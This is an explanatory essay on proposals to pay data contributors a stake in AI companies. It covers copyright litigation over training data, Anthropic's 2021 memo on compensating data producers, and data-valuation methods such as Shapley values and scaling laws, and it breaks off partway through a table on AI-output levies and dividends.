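# Giving data contributors a financial stake in AI companies

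## What data contributors supply and what a stake could give them

AI companies train their systems on text, images, music and personal data. Data contributors are the people whose work, personal data or likeness went into an AI system, with or without their consent. Most never agreed to the use and received nothing for it. One proposed remedy is to give them a stake in the companies, meaning a claim whose value depends on how the company does. A stake can be shares, a portion of revenue, or a dividend funded by either.

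Some proposals would pay a whole population a regular dividend from a levy on AI companies. Others would put company shares in a public fund, or let writers and musicians bargain as a group over royalties. In one case, people sued the face-search company Clearview AI for collecting their photographs and settled for an interest in the company.

### Who the contributors are

Authors, musicians and artists have the most familiar claim, which is copyright. The law gives them control over copying, and training begins with a copy. They also supply material that developers value highly. *Bartz v. Anthropic* is a class action by book authors against the company that makes the Claude models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (January 2026), which determined which exhibits the public could see, refers to an Anthropic employee's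 statement that books are better than web content. It also quotes the plaintiffs' argument, from their brief, that fiction improves a model's prose and that maths and science books improve its coding.

Authors often don't own the copyright to their work, though, so a payment meant for them can stop at the publisher. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes writers whose publishers license their work to AI companies without asking them. The paper adds that writers want to maximise their earnings while the intermediaries want to maximise their own cut, and that some writers who object to unpaid training use AI-generated art themselves.

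Users of online services supply posts, reviews, questions and answers. Most of them accepted terms that give the platform a broad licence, so when a site like Reddit sells an AI company access to this material, the site collects the money. The users' remaining rights come mainly from data protection law.

People whose faces or records a company collected are in a different position, because many of them never meant to publish anything. Their claim rests on privacy and, in some places, on statutes about biometric data. It is largely a claim to be left alone, which money may not satisfy.

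Paid annotators label images and rank a model's answers. Anthropic (2023) described large-scale human feedback of this sort, in a filing to the US Copyright Office, as a way of giving a model its values implicitly. Annotators agreed to the work and received a wage, so theirs is a labour complaint about whether the wage was fair given what the work later earned.

The last group of contributors is the public at large. PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) summarises a September 2026 court filing in which Anthropic said it had to gather practically every public text to build a general-purpose model. Anthropic was trying to show that it had picked up song lyrics only as a byproduct, but the same fact supports a claim that no copyright owner can make alone. If a model needs nearly everything that people have written, then part of its value comes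 from common knowledge, and everyone has some share in that.

One person can belong to several of these groups. A novelist may also post on Reddit and appear in a stranger's photograph. A scheme built on copyright would pay that person only for the novels.

### How training uses data, and why removal is hard

The June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* describes how Anthropic used books. The company gathered copies into a central library, copied selections into "data mixes", and trained its models on the mixes. It kept the library copies as a permanent resource.

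A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. During training, software cuts the text into small pieces called tokens, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The software measures how wrong the prediction was and works out, for every weight, which direction of change would have made the error smaller. It then moves each weight a tiny step that way:

new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

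The gradient is the rate at which the error grows as the weight increases. The software repeats this calculation over trillions of tokens. Training gives the developer a set of weights and does not use up the books. Anthropic's 2023 filing describes the process as deriving facts, patterns, relationships and other "uncopyrightable" information from the input. The word "uncopyrightable" is a legal argument as much as a description, since models can also memorise and repeat passages. The two sides in *Bartz* disputed how much models do this.

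Removing a book's effect from a model's weights is much harder than deleting the book from the training data, because every document adjusted the same weights and each adjustment depended on the ones before it. The only sure method is to retrain the model without the book, at close to the original cost. "Unlearning" methods are faster, but it is hard to verify that they remove information rather than just suppress it.

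Removing data is simpler before training ends. Anthropic told a court in August 2026 that it had halted a training run in 2022 to remove books from two pirate collections, LibGen and PiLiMi, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026). Material that a chatbot looks up on the web when it answers is also easy to withdraw, since the company can stop fetching it. Removing a contributor's training data after a model's release is rarely practical, which is a large part of why the debate focuses on payment.

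### The law on training without permission in late 2026

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported that US courts had not settled by early November whether AI training is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose.

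The judge in *Bartz* compared training to an aspiring writer reading and memorising many books, according to the summary in the US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, but found that downloading pirated copies and keeping them in a library was not transformative. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion in cash. *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month as *Bartz*, was also closely tied to the facts of its case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) concludes that the two rulings left fair use to depend on the facts of later cases.

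The Third Circuit, the first appeals court to rule, held on September 29, 2026 that ROSS Intelligence, a defunct legal research start-up, had infringed 2,243 headnotes, the short case summaries in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) stresses that ROSS had trained a system meant to compete with Westlaw. Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges were careful to say this was not a generative AI case. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues that the court's reasoning still bears on generative AI cases.

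Two pending cases concern generative models directly. In one, news publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works are suing OpenAI in New York and await a ruling. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the US government has sided with OpenAI on fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which backs neither party, told the court that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

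In a California case, music publishers have asked a judge to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replies that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). At one hearing this autumn the judge appeared open to the fair use defence (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*), but at a later one the judge called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). The publishers' separate claims over more than 20,000 songs failed, but they may try again (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

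Fair use is an American doctrine. In the EU, the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work mine it for data, even for commercial purposes, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. Authors who object must therefore opt out. Lawyers still disagree about how well this exception fits generative AI. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs and publish a summary of their training content.

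The UK's exception for computational analysis covers only non-commercial research, so on its face a company training a commercial model there needs a licence. But copyright is territorial, and the rule does little about models trained in other countries. Data protection law in both places also gives people rights to object to the processing of their personal data and to have it erased. The right to erasure is hard to apply to a finished model because of the technical problem described above.

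These rules determine contributors' bargaining power but don't give them a stake. A developer facing large copyright damages might offer contributors shares, but one that is free to train without permission has no copyright reason to do so.

### Anthropic's 2021 memo

People inside Anthropic considered giving data contributors a stake before the lawsuits over generative models began. In the summer of 2021, a few months after the company's founding, its leadership circulated an internal memo titled "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers". The memo became public as an exhibit in *Bartz*, and RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) describes it with extracts. RadicalxChange is an advocacy group that has long wanted data contributors to be paid, so it has good reason to like the memo.

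The memo argued that large companies were using the labour of scattered people to train models, keeping the profits, and in the long run making that labour obsolete. It predicted that if nothing changed, AI companies would become more unpopular but keep taking the data, creators would get angry and try to restrict access to their work, and governments would crack down, probably on AI in general.

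The proposed alternative was to treat a trained model as something like a separate company. The people whose data trained it would hold equity in proportion to their contribution and receive a fraction of its profits. AI companies would first grant this voluntarily, then it would become a norm, and eventually the law would guarantee it. The proposal described the result as a kind of "guaranteed basic capital".

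It is unclear who wrote the memo. RadicalxChange's March notice, *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026), credits the framework to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a later essay, the group says it does not know who the author was, and that Amodei, the co-founder Chris Olah and the researcher Andy Jones commented in the margins. The later account is more careful and probably better. On that account, the memo is evidence that senior people took the idea seriously, but not that it was company policy.

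In the comments, Jones compared the economics of supplying data to farming and forestry, where many small suppliers provide an essential input and the structure of the market stops any one buyer from taking all the value. Amodei thought such an arrangement might eventually emerge, but "not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony", and hoped to avoid that conflict by proposing the arrangement at the start.

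Anthropic did not do so. In June 2021, around the time of the memo, Anthropic's Ben Mann downloaded at least five million books from LibGen, knowing that they were pirated, according to the court's *Order on Fair Use* in *Bartz*. RadicalxChange attributes the plan's failure to competition, arguing that no company can afford to give out ownership for data that its rivals use for free. This is plausible, since one of the memo's comments mentions "collective action problems", but it is the group's inference.

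In a June 2026 essay, Amodei instead suggested that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could fund a universal basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, as Fortune (2026) reported. RadicalxChange prefers the 2021 version, arguing that a transfer lasts only while it is politically convenient and that ownership is harder to take away. How hard ownership is to take away depends on the terms of the shares.

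### Shares, dilution and votes

A share is part of the ownership of a company. Its holder gets part of what is left after the company has paid its staff, suppliers and lenders, either as a dividend or through a rise in the share's price. Most companies don't have to pay dividends, and fast-growing ones usually don't.

Dilution happens when a company issues new shares and the existing ones become a smaller part of the whole. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has 100 million shares, and contributors hold 10 million of them, or 10%. If the company sells 25 million new shares to investors at $10 each, it gains $250 million in cash. The contributors' portion falls to 8%, but their shares are still worth $100 million. If the company instead gives those 25 million shares away, say to staff, it receives no cash, so each share falls to $8 and the contributors lose $20 million. AI companies often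 issue shares to raise money and pay staff, so a promise of "10% of the company" means little without a rule on dilution.

Shares normally carry votes, mainly to elect the directors who oversee management. But a company can issue shares with ten votes each to its founders and shares with no votes to everyone else. The non-voting shares pay the same as the others but give their holders no say in how the company is run.

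In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares on a stock exchange for the first time. Before that, shareholders often struggle to sell, and the price is whatever investors agreed in the last funding round. Anthropic filed its IPO prospectus on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists nearly 100 pages of risks to investors, including copyright liability. A big court win for authors would lower Anthropic's share price, so an author who held shares could gain from the ruling but would lose money on the shares.

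### Three purposes and four questions

People who propose a stake want at least three things from it, and they are easy to run together.

Compensation is meant to make up for past harm. Cash does this directly, but shares do it only if the company prospers. People who are compensated in shares therefore also bear the risk that the company that harmed them will fail.

A stake would make a developer more careful in future only if its cost fell on the people who make the decisions and rose when they behaved badly. Issuing new shares to contributors does cost the existing owners something, because it dilutes their holdings. But a fixed percentage that everyone receives whatever the company does would not deter bad behavior.

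A financial stake gives contributors a say in decisions only if it comes with votes, a board seat or a contractual veto. Voting shares don't provide that say if they are spread so thinly over millions of people that nobody can use them. A contributor can also get some control without a stake through an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something.

The memo's own case for equity fits none of the three very well. It is mostly about keeping the data coming and preventing a backlash. That may be a sound bargain for both sides, but its aim is not to repair a harm or restrain a company.

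The same four questions apply to every arrangement, and the memo shows how much they can leave open:

- *Who receives the money?* The memo's answer was the people whose data trained the model, in proportion to what they supplied. That presupposes some way of measuring each contribution.
- *What triggers payment?* Profit from the model. A developer that spends everything it earns on the next model would owe nothing for years.
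- *Who controls the stake?* RadicalxChange's account describes equity and profits but mentions no votes, and no body that would act for the holders.
- *What does it leave out?* Anyone whom the model harms without having used their data, such as a worker it replaces or a person it defames. It also does nothing for someone who wanted their photograph removed and had no interest in owning part of the company that took it.

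## How much one person's data is worth

Anthropic's 2021 memo proposed to pay contributors in proportion to what they supplied, which requires estimating what each person's data is worth. Data as a whole is valuable, since no company can build a model without it. But the price of one person's data tends towards zero, because a buyer can copy it cheaply and other people's data contains much the same information.

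### Data that anyone can copy

In a competitive market, sellers undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of supplying one more unit, which for a file is almost nothing. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, conclude that people who produce information can earn a return only if something limits its circulation, such as copyright, secrecy or a monopoly, or if a government pays for the work. They expect AI to weaken some of these protections. For example, copyright covers an article's wording but not its facts, which AI makes much easier to extract. The paper is sympathetic to contributors, as Prewitt works at RadicalxChange, but this part of its economics is standard.

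In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. Data is what economists call "nonrival", meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Any number of companies can train on the same million labelled images, so society gains when many firms use the same data. But a firm that owns data may hoard it for fear that a competitor will use it to take its customers. Jones and Tonetti give the example of hospitals that each train skin-cancer software on their own patients' images, when software trained on every hospital's images could help doctors everywhere. In their model, giving consumers ownership of their data produces close to the best possible outcome, because consumers weigh their privacy against the money and then sell to every interested firm.

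That result depends on assuming that consumers can't commit to selling to only one firm, and that firms don't use data to charge some customers more or refuse them insurance. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous?* objects that the conclusion depends on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. For someone whose writing trained a language model, the bigger problem may be that few companies train large models, since selling the same text many times makes up for a low price only if there are many buyers.

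### What other people's data gives away

A second sale of the same data is cheap because data can be copied. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Too Much Data* that the price of the first sale can also collapse, because people who share data about themselves also reveal information about others who resemble them. Economists call this kind of side effect an externality.

An online platform might have two users whose tastes are almost identical. Information about either user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values her privacy at 1/2, so she sells. Her data tells the platform nearly everything about the second user too, so he has little privacy left to protect and will accept a price near zero. His sale would reveal her tastes as well, so her price also falls to near zero. The platform gets both users' data for almost nothing, even if the second user would have paid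 a great deal to keep his private.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this:

price of a user's data = value the user puts on privacy × extra information that the user's own data reveals

Each person's data adds less information as more people share theirs. In one version of the model, two users each value their privacy at 1, and each one's data is a noisy measurement of their tastes. If their tastes have a correlation of ρ, the platform pays each of them (2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²)). Each user gets 0.50 if their tastes are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 0.22 if the correlation is 0.9. In the second case, the platform pays 0.44 in total, which is less than it would pay for one person's data alone.

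A low price is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about privacy. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. In some cases, people would be better off overall if nobody could sell data. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer a remedy in which an intermediary processes each person's data before the platform receives it and removes whatever is informative about other people.

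The model is about predicting people's behaviour, so it applies only partly to a novel or a forum answer. In the model, a user's price falls because the user has less privacy left to lose. A novelist's reasons for holding out, such as the fear of competing with a machine, may not weaken when other novelists sell, although the developer will pay less for one more novel when it already has a million. The platform in the model also makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, which give it all the bargaining power. That is a fair description of one user facing a large company, but less so of a big publisher.

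### The Shapley value

If market prices are no guide, one alternative is to calculate a fair share directly. The usual tool is the Shapley value, from the branch of game theory that studies how groups divide what they produce together. Imagine that the data sources arrive one at a time, in random order, and credit each one with whatever it adds on arrival. A source's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For source *i* among *n* sources:

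φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S with i) − V(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of sources that leaves out *i*. V(S) is the value of a model trained on that group, |S| is the number of sources in it, and the fraction with factorials is the chance that exactly this group arrives before *i*.

Suppose sources A and B are near-duplicates, such as two encyclopedias covering the same topics. Either one alone adds 6 to a model's value, and both together still add 6. Source C has nothing in common with them and adds 4, so the full set is worth 10.

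| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **4** |

The Shapley shares are 3, 3 and 4. But a buyer who already has B loses nothing if A withdraws, so A can't demand any payment alone. The same is true of B if the buyer already has A. If both withdraw, the buyer loses 6, so together they can demand up to 6. This gap is the basic economic case for contributors to bargain as a group, and it widens as the number of contributors grows. If a million people supplied near-duplicates, each would have a Shapley share of six millionths and no individual bargaining power, while the group's contribution would still be 6.

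The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four conditions listed in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026). The shares add up to the total value, equivalent contributors get equal shares, a source that never adds anything gets nothing, and shares calculated for separate tasks can be added together. These conditions seem reasonable, but the owner of A might still object to the result. C gets more than A because it has no substitute, even though A could have produced 6 alone and C only 4.

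The rule is also open to cheating. If A's owner submits the same encyclopedia again under another name, the three near-duplicates each get a share of 2, so A's owner collects 4 and B's share falls from 3 to 2. Any real scheme would need to detect copies, which is difficult because web pages often quote one another.

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI (2024)* proposed dividing AI revenue this way and called the method "Shapley Royalty Share". When a user generates a picture, the system estimates how much each group of artists' work contributed to it and pays each artist according to the resulting Shapley share. The method determines how to split the money, but a company's reason to pay has to come from a contract, a law or a threat to withdraw data.

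### Why exact attribution is expensive

Each extra source doubles the number of groups that sources can form. Three sources form eight groups, counting the empty one, and thirty form more than a billion. A large training set contains billions of documents. In principle, the developer has to train a new model on every group to learn its value, which is why *Local Shapley* (2026) calls exact computation prohibitive.

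Researchers approximate instead. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses 64 random orders of arrival instead of every possible order, and trains small stand-in models instead of the full one. *Local Shapley* considers only the training examples relevant to a given prediction. These shortcuts reduce the computation, but they rely on assumptions that may not hold. For example, a source that helps a small model may be redundant for a large one.

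Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They estimate how much worse a model would do on some test question *t* if one document *z* had been missing from its *n* training documents:

rise in error on t without z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the model's error, and ∇L(z) is its gradient on the document, a list with one number for each weight. ∇L(t) is the same list for the test question. If the two lists point in similar directions, training on the document also helped with the question. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the error curves as the weights move. Its inverse adjusts for that curvature, because the same gradient shifts the weights further where the error curves less.

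For a model with 10 billion weights, H has 10²⁰ entries, which is too many to store. Researchers can calculate the effect of H on a list of numbers without storing H, but they still need a gradient for every document they want to score. The formula also assumes that removing one document would change the weights only slightly and that training has settled at the lowest point of the error, but training runs for large language models usually stop before that.

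For paying people, what influence functions measure may be a bigger problem than their inaccuracy. *ANML* (2026) notes that they approximate the effect of leaving one item out. In the example above, even a perfectly accurate leave-one-out score would be zero for both encyclopedias.

### How reliable attribution is

Wührl and colleagues concluded in 2026 that attribution for language models is "still largely unsolved". One obstacle is that commercial developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check a claim about whose work mattered. Another is that people want different things from attribution. A newspaper that broke a story needs credit, for example, but nobody needs credit for the fact that grass is green. Software can sometimes trace a fact by matching strings of text, but it can't trace a novelist's style that way.

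*ANML* adds that Shapley methods score every source by one fixed measure, such as accuracy on a test. Scientific data is valuable in different ways in different fields, and no single test captures that. *ANML* instead weights data by its origin and quality, which shows who contributed good data but not whose data made a difference to the finished model. A payment scheme would have to choose which of the two to reward, and the resulting payments could be quite different.

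The law professor Matthew Sag argues that royalty collection in music doesn't transfer to language models, for technical and economic reasons. Bodies like ASCAP, which collects fees for songwriters, can work from records of which songs a station played, but a model's answer doesn't come with a list of the works behind it.

A source's contribution is easier to estimate when an AI system looks the source up than when the system was trained on it. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes Index, a scheme that aims to pay publishers and independent creators when AI agents use their work, according to each source's estimated Shapley value. An agent that consults 12 web pages can keep a record of them. Those pages can form 4,096 different groups, and testing a group means asking for the answer again with only those pages, without retraining the model. Index does not pay people for work that was used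 to train the model.

Even with perfect records of use, there is more than one way to divide the money. *Compensation Design* compares two rules from music streaming. Suppose two subscribers pay $10 each, and one plays a folk singer 10 times while the other plays a pop star 90 times. If the service pools the money and divides it in proportion to total plays, the folk singer gets $2. If it divides each subscriber's payment among the artists that subscriber played, the folk singer gets $10.

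### Dividing payment by the training mixture

In a newer proposal, Glen Weyl, the economist who founded RadicalxChange, and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez argue that a payment scheme needs only workable estimates for broad kinds of contributors, not a price for each document. According to RadicalxChange, developers already produce both inputs the method needs. The training mixture, the proportions in which a developer combines its data sources, determines how to divide the money. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the amount of data, determine how large the total should be.

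The mixture is a clever choice because developers work hard to get it right. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer sorts its data into domains such as GitHub, books and Wikipedia, trains models on different mixtures, and fits a formula that predicts the error for any mixture. It then picks the proportions with the lowest predicted error on the tasks it cares about. A developer that included too large a share of books would end up with a worse model, so the proportions are some evidence of what it values. They also cost nothing extra to produce.

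But a mixture describes domains, not people. If books make up 10% of the mixture and the pot is $100 million, authors as a group get $10 million, and the method doesn't determine how to divide it among them. RadicalxChange hopes payments would concentrate on data that measurably improves a model, but within a domain that depends on a second rule for dividing the money. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models two creators, one of whom supplies better data at a higher cost. Splitting the money equally leaves the better creator with less per unit of quality than the other. Paying by quality removes that penalty without changing the creators' combined payoff, but it requires the kind of measurement the mixture method was supposed to avoid.

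The weights also depend on what the developer is trying to build. A company building a coding assistant will favour GitHub and give novels less weight than a company building a storyteller would, so the same novel earns different amounts at each. That seems reasonable if the payment is based on usefulness. It is harder to defend if the payment is meant to make up for taking the novel without permission, since both companies did the same thing.

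A domain's weight can also differ a lot from the amount of data in it. Apple's *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports that developers can usefully repeat a scarce collection 15 to 20 times during training. The best number depends on the size of the collection, the computing budget and the size of the model. A billion-token collection makes up 0.1% of a trillion-token training run if developers use it once, and 2% if they use it 20 times. Its owners would earn 20 times as much if they were paid by weight, although the model learns less from each repetition.

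Data from one domain can also make data from another more or less useful. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, 2026) estimates the size of this effect. As predicted, models trained on mixtures with favourable estimates did better than those trained on mixtures with unfavourable ones. If code makes mathematics text more useful, programmers deserve some of the credit for its value, but they don't get it if credit is split in proportion to weight.

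Today a developer sets the data mixture only to improve the model. Once the weight given to each source affects how much contributors are paid, the developer has a reason to use more cheap data, or to report a mixture that it didn't use. Outsiders would need access to training records to catch this.

The scaling-law half of the method seems weaker to me than the mixture half, if the aim is a sum of money.

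 A typical one has this form:

value of D tokens of data = c − b × D^(−β)

The constants b, c and β come from experiments. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) points out that such a law measures data only by its size and assumes every sample is equally good. It would therefore assign the same value to a textbook and to spam of the same length.

A small β also means steeply diminishing returns. In image-recognition studies that Jones and Tonetti compiled, β averaged 0.082, so doubling the data cut errors by less than 6%. If a million people supplied equal amounts of data to such a system and one of them left, the error would rise by less than one part in ten million. If the company paid each person for the damage that their own departure would do, the payments would together cover a rise in the error of about 8%, even though there would be no system if everyone left.

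A scaling law predicts a model's error, not its profits, which also depend on chips, engineers and customers. Suppose that data and computing power together earn $10 and that neither earns anything alone. Removing either one loses the full $10, so the owners of each could claim all of it. Shapley's rule would give them $5 each. A scaling law can help in a negotiation by showing how much extra computing power would make up for a shortage of data, but it doesn't determine what share of the $10 each owner deserves.

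### What a person could earn

Estimates of what a person could earn from their data range from a few dollars to several thousand dollars a year. Most of the difference comes from how much money is shared and how many people share it. The profits in this table are hypothetical, and the other rows use US GDP of roughly $90,000 per person.

| Money to share | Who shares it | Each person's amount per year |
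|---|---|---|
| 10% of one company's $10 billion profit | 1 billion people worldwide | $1 |
| 10% of an industry's $100 billion profit | 340 million US residents | $29 |
| 5% of US GDP | US residents | $4,500 |
| Two-thirds of 10% of US GDP | US residents | $6,000 |

The 5% figure comes from Jones and Tonetti, who call it a "casual guess" at what data contributes to the economy and treat 10% as an upper bound. The 5% covers all data, including driving records and medical scans, not just data used to train AI models.

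The large sums in Eric Posner and Glen Weyl's book *Radical Markets* (2018) rest on the idea that data is a form of labour, which companies underpay because they have market power. The sums are that large only if AI becomes a big part of the economy and the people who supply data receive about the share that workers traditionally get elsewhere. The last row of the table is based on both assumptions, and gives a household of four $24,000 a year. Posner and Weyl also expect new uses for data to delay or offset diminishing returns. If they are right, each additional person's data stays valuable for longer, and the gap between what people could bargain for and their share of the total is smaller.

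Only part of these amounts is extra income. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms raise prices because they know customers can resell their data, and so capture some of what customers earn from it. In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti accept that Tesla buyers would pay more for their cars, but say that fees from selling the driving data to several firms could offset the increase.

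Another way to get a large total is to estimate the cost of paying people to write the training text again. Ten trillion tokens is about 7.5 trillion words. At 500 words an hour, writing them would take 15 billion hours. At $10 an hour, that would cost $150 billion, or a one-time payment of $150 to each of a billion equal contributors. No company would pay that for text it can copy for free, but text can take a lot of work to write even if its price is near zero.

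People with rare data can earn much more than any of these averages, provided they know it is rare. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) models a market in which developers can test a dataset's quality by running training experiments, while its owner has only a rough idea of it. A developer that finds the data is rare has little reason to tell the owner.

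*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) reports prices of €0.30 to €2 per track for independent music, so a musician with 50 tracks would get €15 to €100. HarperCollins splits its AI licensing money equally with its authors. But only 7 of the 24 major deals that the paper examined paid the people who created the data. In the other 17, the money went to intermediaries. Reddit's users, News Corp's journalists and Wiley's researchers got none of it.

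## Data dividends paid from a levy on AI companies

Under a data dividend, the government charges AI companies a levy and pays everyone the same amount. This avoids the problems of valuing each person's data and of intermediaries keeping the money. The government still has to decide how much to charge, what to charge for, and what rights the companies get in return.

### From "data as labor" to California

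The idea began with payments for individual contributions. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that online services depend on ordinary people's unpaid contributions and should pay them small amounts for the useful ones. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Lanier, Glen Weyl and three other researchers, argued that companies should pay for data as they pay for work. Instagram, for example, became a billion-dollar company with 13 employees while its users supplied the photographs for free, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom wants companies collecting personal data to share the wealth with Californians* (2019).

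California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took up the idea in his annual address on February 12, 2019. In a passage quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, he said consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data". He had asked his team to design a "Data Dividend".

By May, several designs were under discussion, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state could set up a version of Alaska's Permanent Fund, which saves part of that state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. It could also tax companies and pass on the proceeds, or companies could pay consumers who let them sell their information, though that would be a sale rather than a dividend. Officials had little idea what the data was worth, because companies keep their valuations private. Olaf Groth, who runs an advisory firm, told the newspaper that a small percentage of revenue, divided among so many customers,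 would probably be "too tiny to matter much".

The advocacy group Common Sense Media told the broadcaster KQED that it would propose a bill within weeks, and a state senator's plan for a committee to study the question passed its first vote. But the 2024 Los Angeles Times column *Newsom and lawmakers bow to Google, sticking it to the news industry* said "nothing came of" the dividend. In June 2026 Newsom, who was considering a run for president, called for a public stake in AI, according to CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom proposes federal billionaire tax* (2026).

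### Schneier and Raghavan's AI Dividend

*The AI Dividend*, a short essay by security expert Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan (2023), applied the idea to generative AI across the whole US. Their policy text with the same title (Raghavan and Schneier, 2023) set out the detailed rules.

A company would owe $0.001 for each word its AI generated in the US, with similar fees for images and other output. Companies with annual revenue of $10 million or less would be exempt, but foreign providers would pay whatever their size, so that nobody could avoid the fee by moving abroad. Companies would pay monthly into a fund at the Commerce Department. Each quarter the department would keep at most 1% for administrative costs and pay out the rest in equal shares. The payments would go to every US resident in the essay's version, but only to adults in the policy text. The first payment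 would be a paper cheque, so that people would notice it.

In return, the companies would get a compulsory licence to train on public data. A compulsory licence lets someone use a work without the owner's permission for a fee set by law. American musicians rely on one when they record a cover version.

This licence seems to add little. Schneier and Raghavan say that it would not override copyright law. If the courts decide that training is fair use, companies can train without a licence, and if they decide that it isn't, this licence won't protect companies from authors' lawsuits. It would be worth a lot to companies only if it did override copyright, but then authors would lose most of their bargaining power.

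### What the fee would cost

A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, so the levy on a million tokens of output would be about $750. A reader of Schneier's blog noted in 2023 that this was about 350 times what OpenAI then charged for GPT-3.5. Prices now vary more widely. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, lists $40 per million output tokens. The other current prices in this table come from a list OpenAI published in early autumn 2026, before it released GPT-6.2.

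| Model | Price per million output tokens | Levy as a multiple of the price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | about $2 | 375 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | 1,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | 75 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | 15 |

These multiples overstate the effect on a customer's bill, because customers also pay for the text that a model reads. If Fable 5.2 reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million, the bill is $120 at standard prices, and the levy would be about six times that.

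Raghavan and Schneier anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that even a fee of 100 times the cost of generating text would be affordable for most uses because human writing costs so much more. This is true for some uses. A person who writes 500 words an hour for $10 costs 2 cents a word, which is 20 times the fee, and few businesses would refuse to pay an extra $1 for a 1,000-word article. But much of what models write now is text that nobody would pay a person to write, such as the reasoning and discarded drafts of a coding agent. Under the policy text, the fee applies to words when a model first produces them, so these would presumably count. An agent that writes a million tokens while fixing a bug would owe $750, even if the fix was worth less.

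A flat fee per word also raises the price of the cheapest models by the largest proportion. It would make GPT-6 Luna's output 1,501 times as expensive and GPT-6 Astra's 16 times as expensive. A levy set as a percentage of the price would raise both by the same proportion. At 10%, the levy on Fable 5.2 would be $4 per million output tokens, or about 0.0005 cents per word, which is less than a hundredth of what Schneier and Raghavan proposed.

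### What dividend it would pay

Schneier and Raghavan expected their fee to provide each person with "a couple hundred dollars" a year. To raise $200 per person at $0.001 a word, AI would have to generate 200,000 words a year for every resident, or about 550 a day. That volume is plausible at today's prices, but people would use AI less if prices were many times higher.

How much less is a guess, but the arithmetic is simple. If companies add the whole levy to their prices:

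levy revenue = S × t / (1 + t)^ε

Here S is the companies' sales before the levy, t is the levy as a multiple of the price, and ε is how strongly use responds to price. Doubling the price halves use if ε is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if ε is 2. The table assumes US sales of $100 billion a year, all at Fable 5.2's output price, and 340 million residents.

| Levy | Dividend per person if ε = 1 | Companies' remaining sales | Dividend per person if ε = 2 | Companies' remaining sales |
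|---|---|---|---|---|
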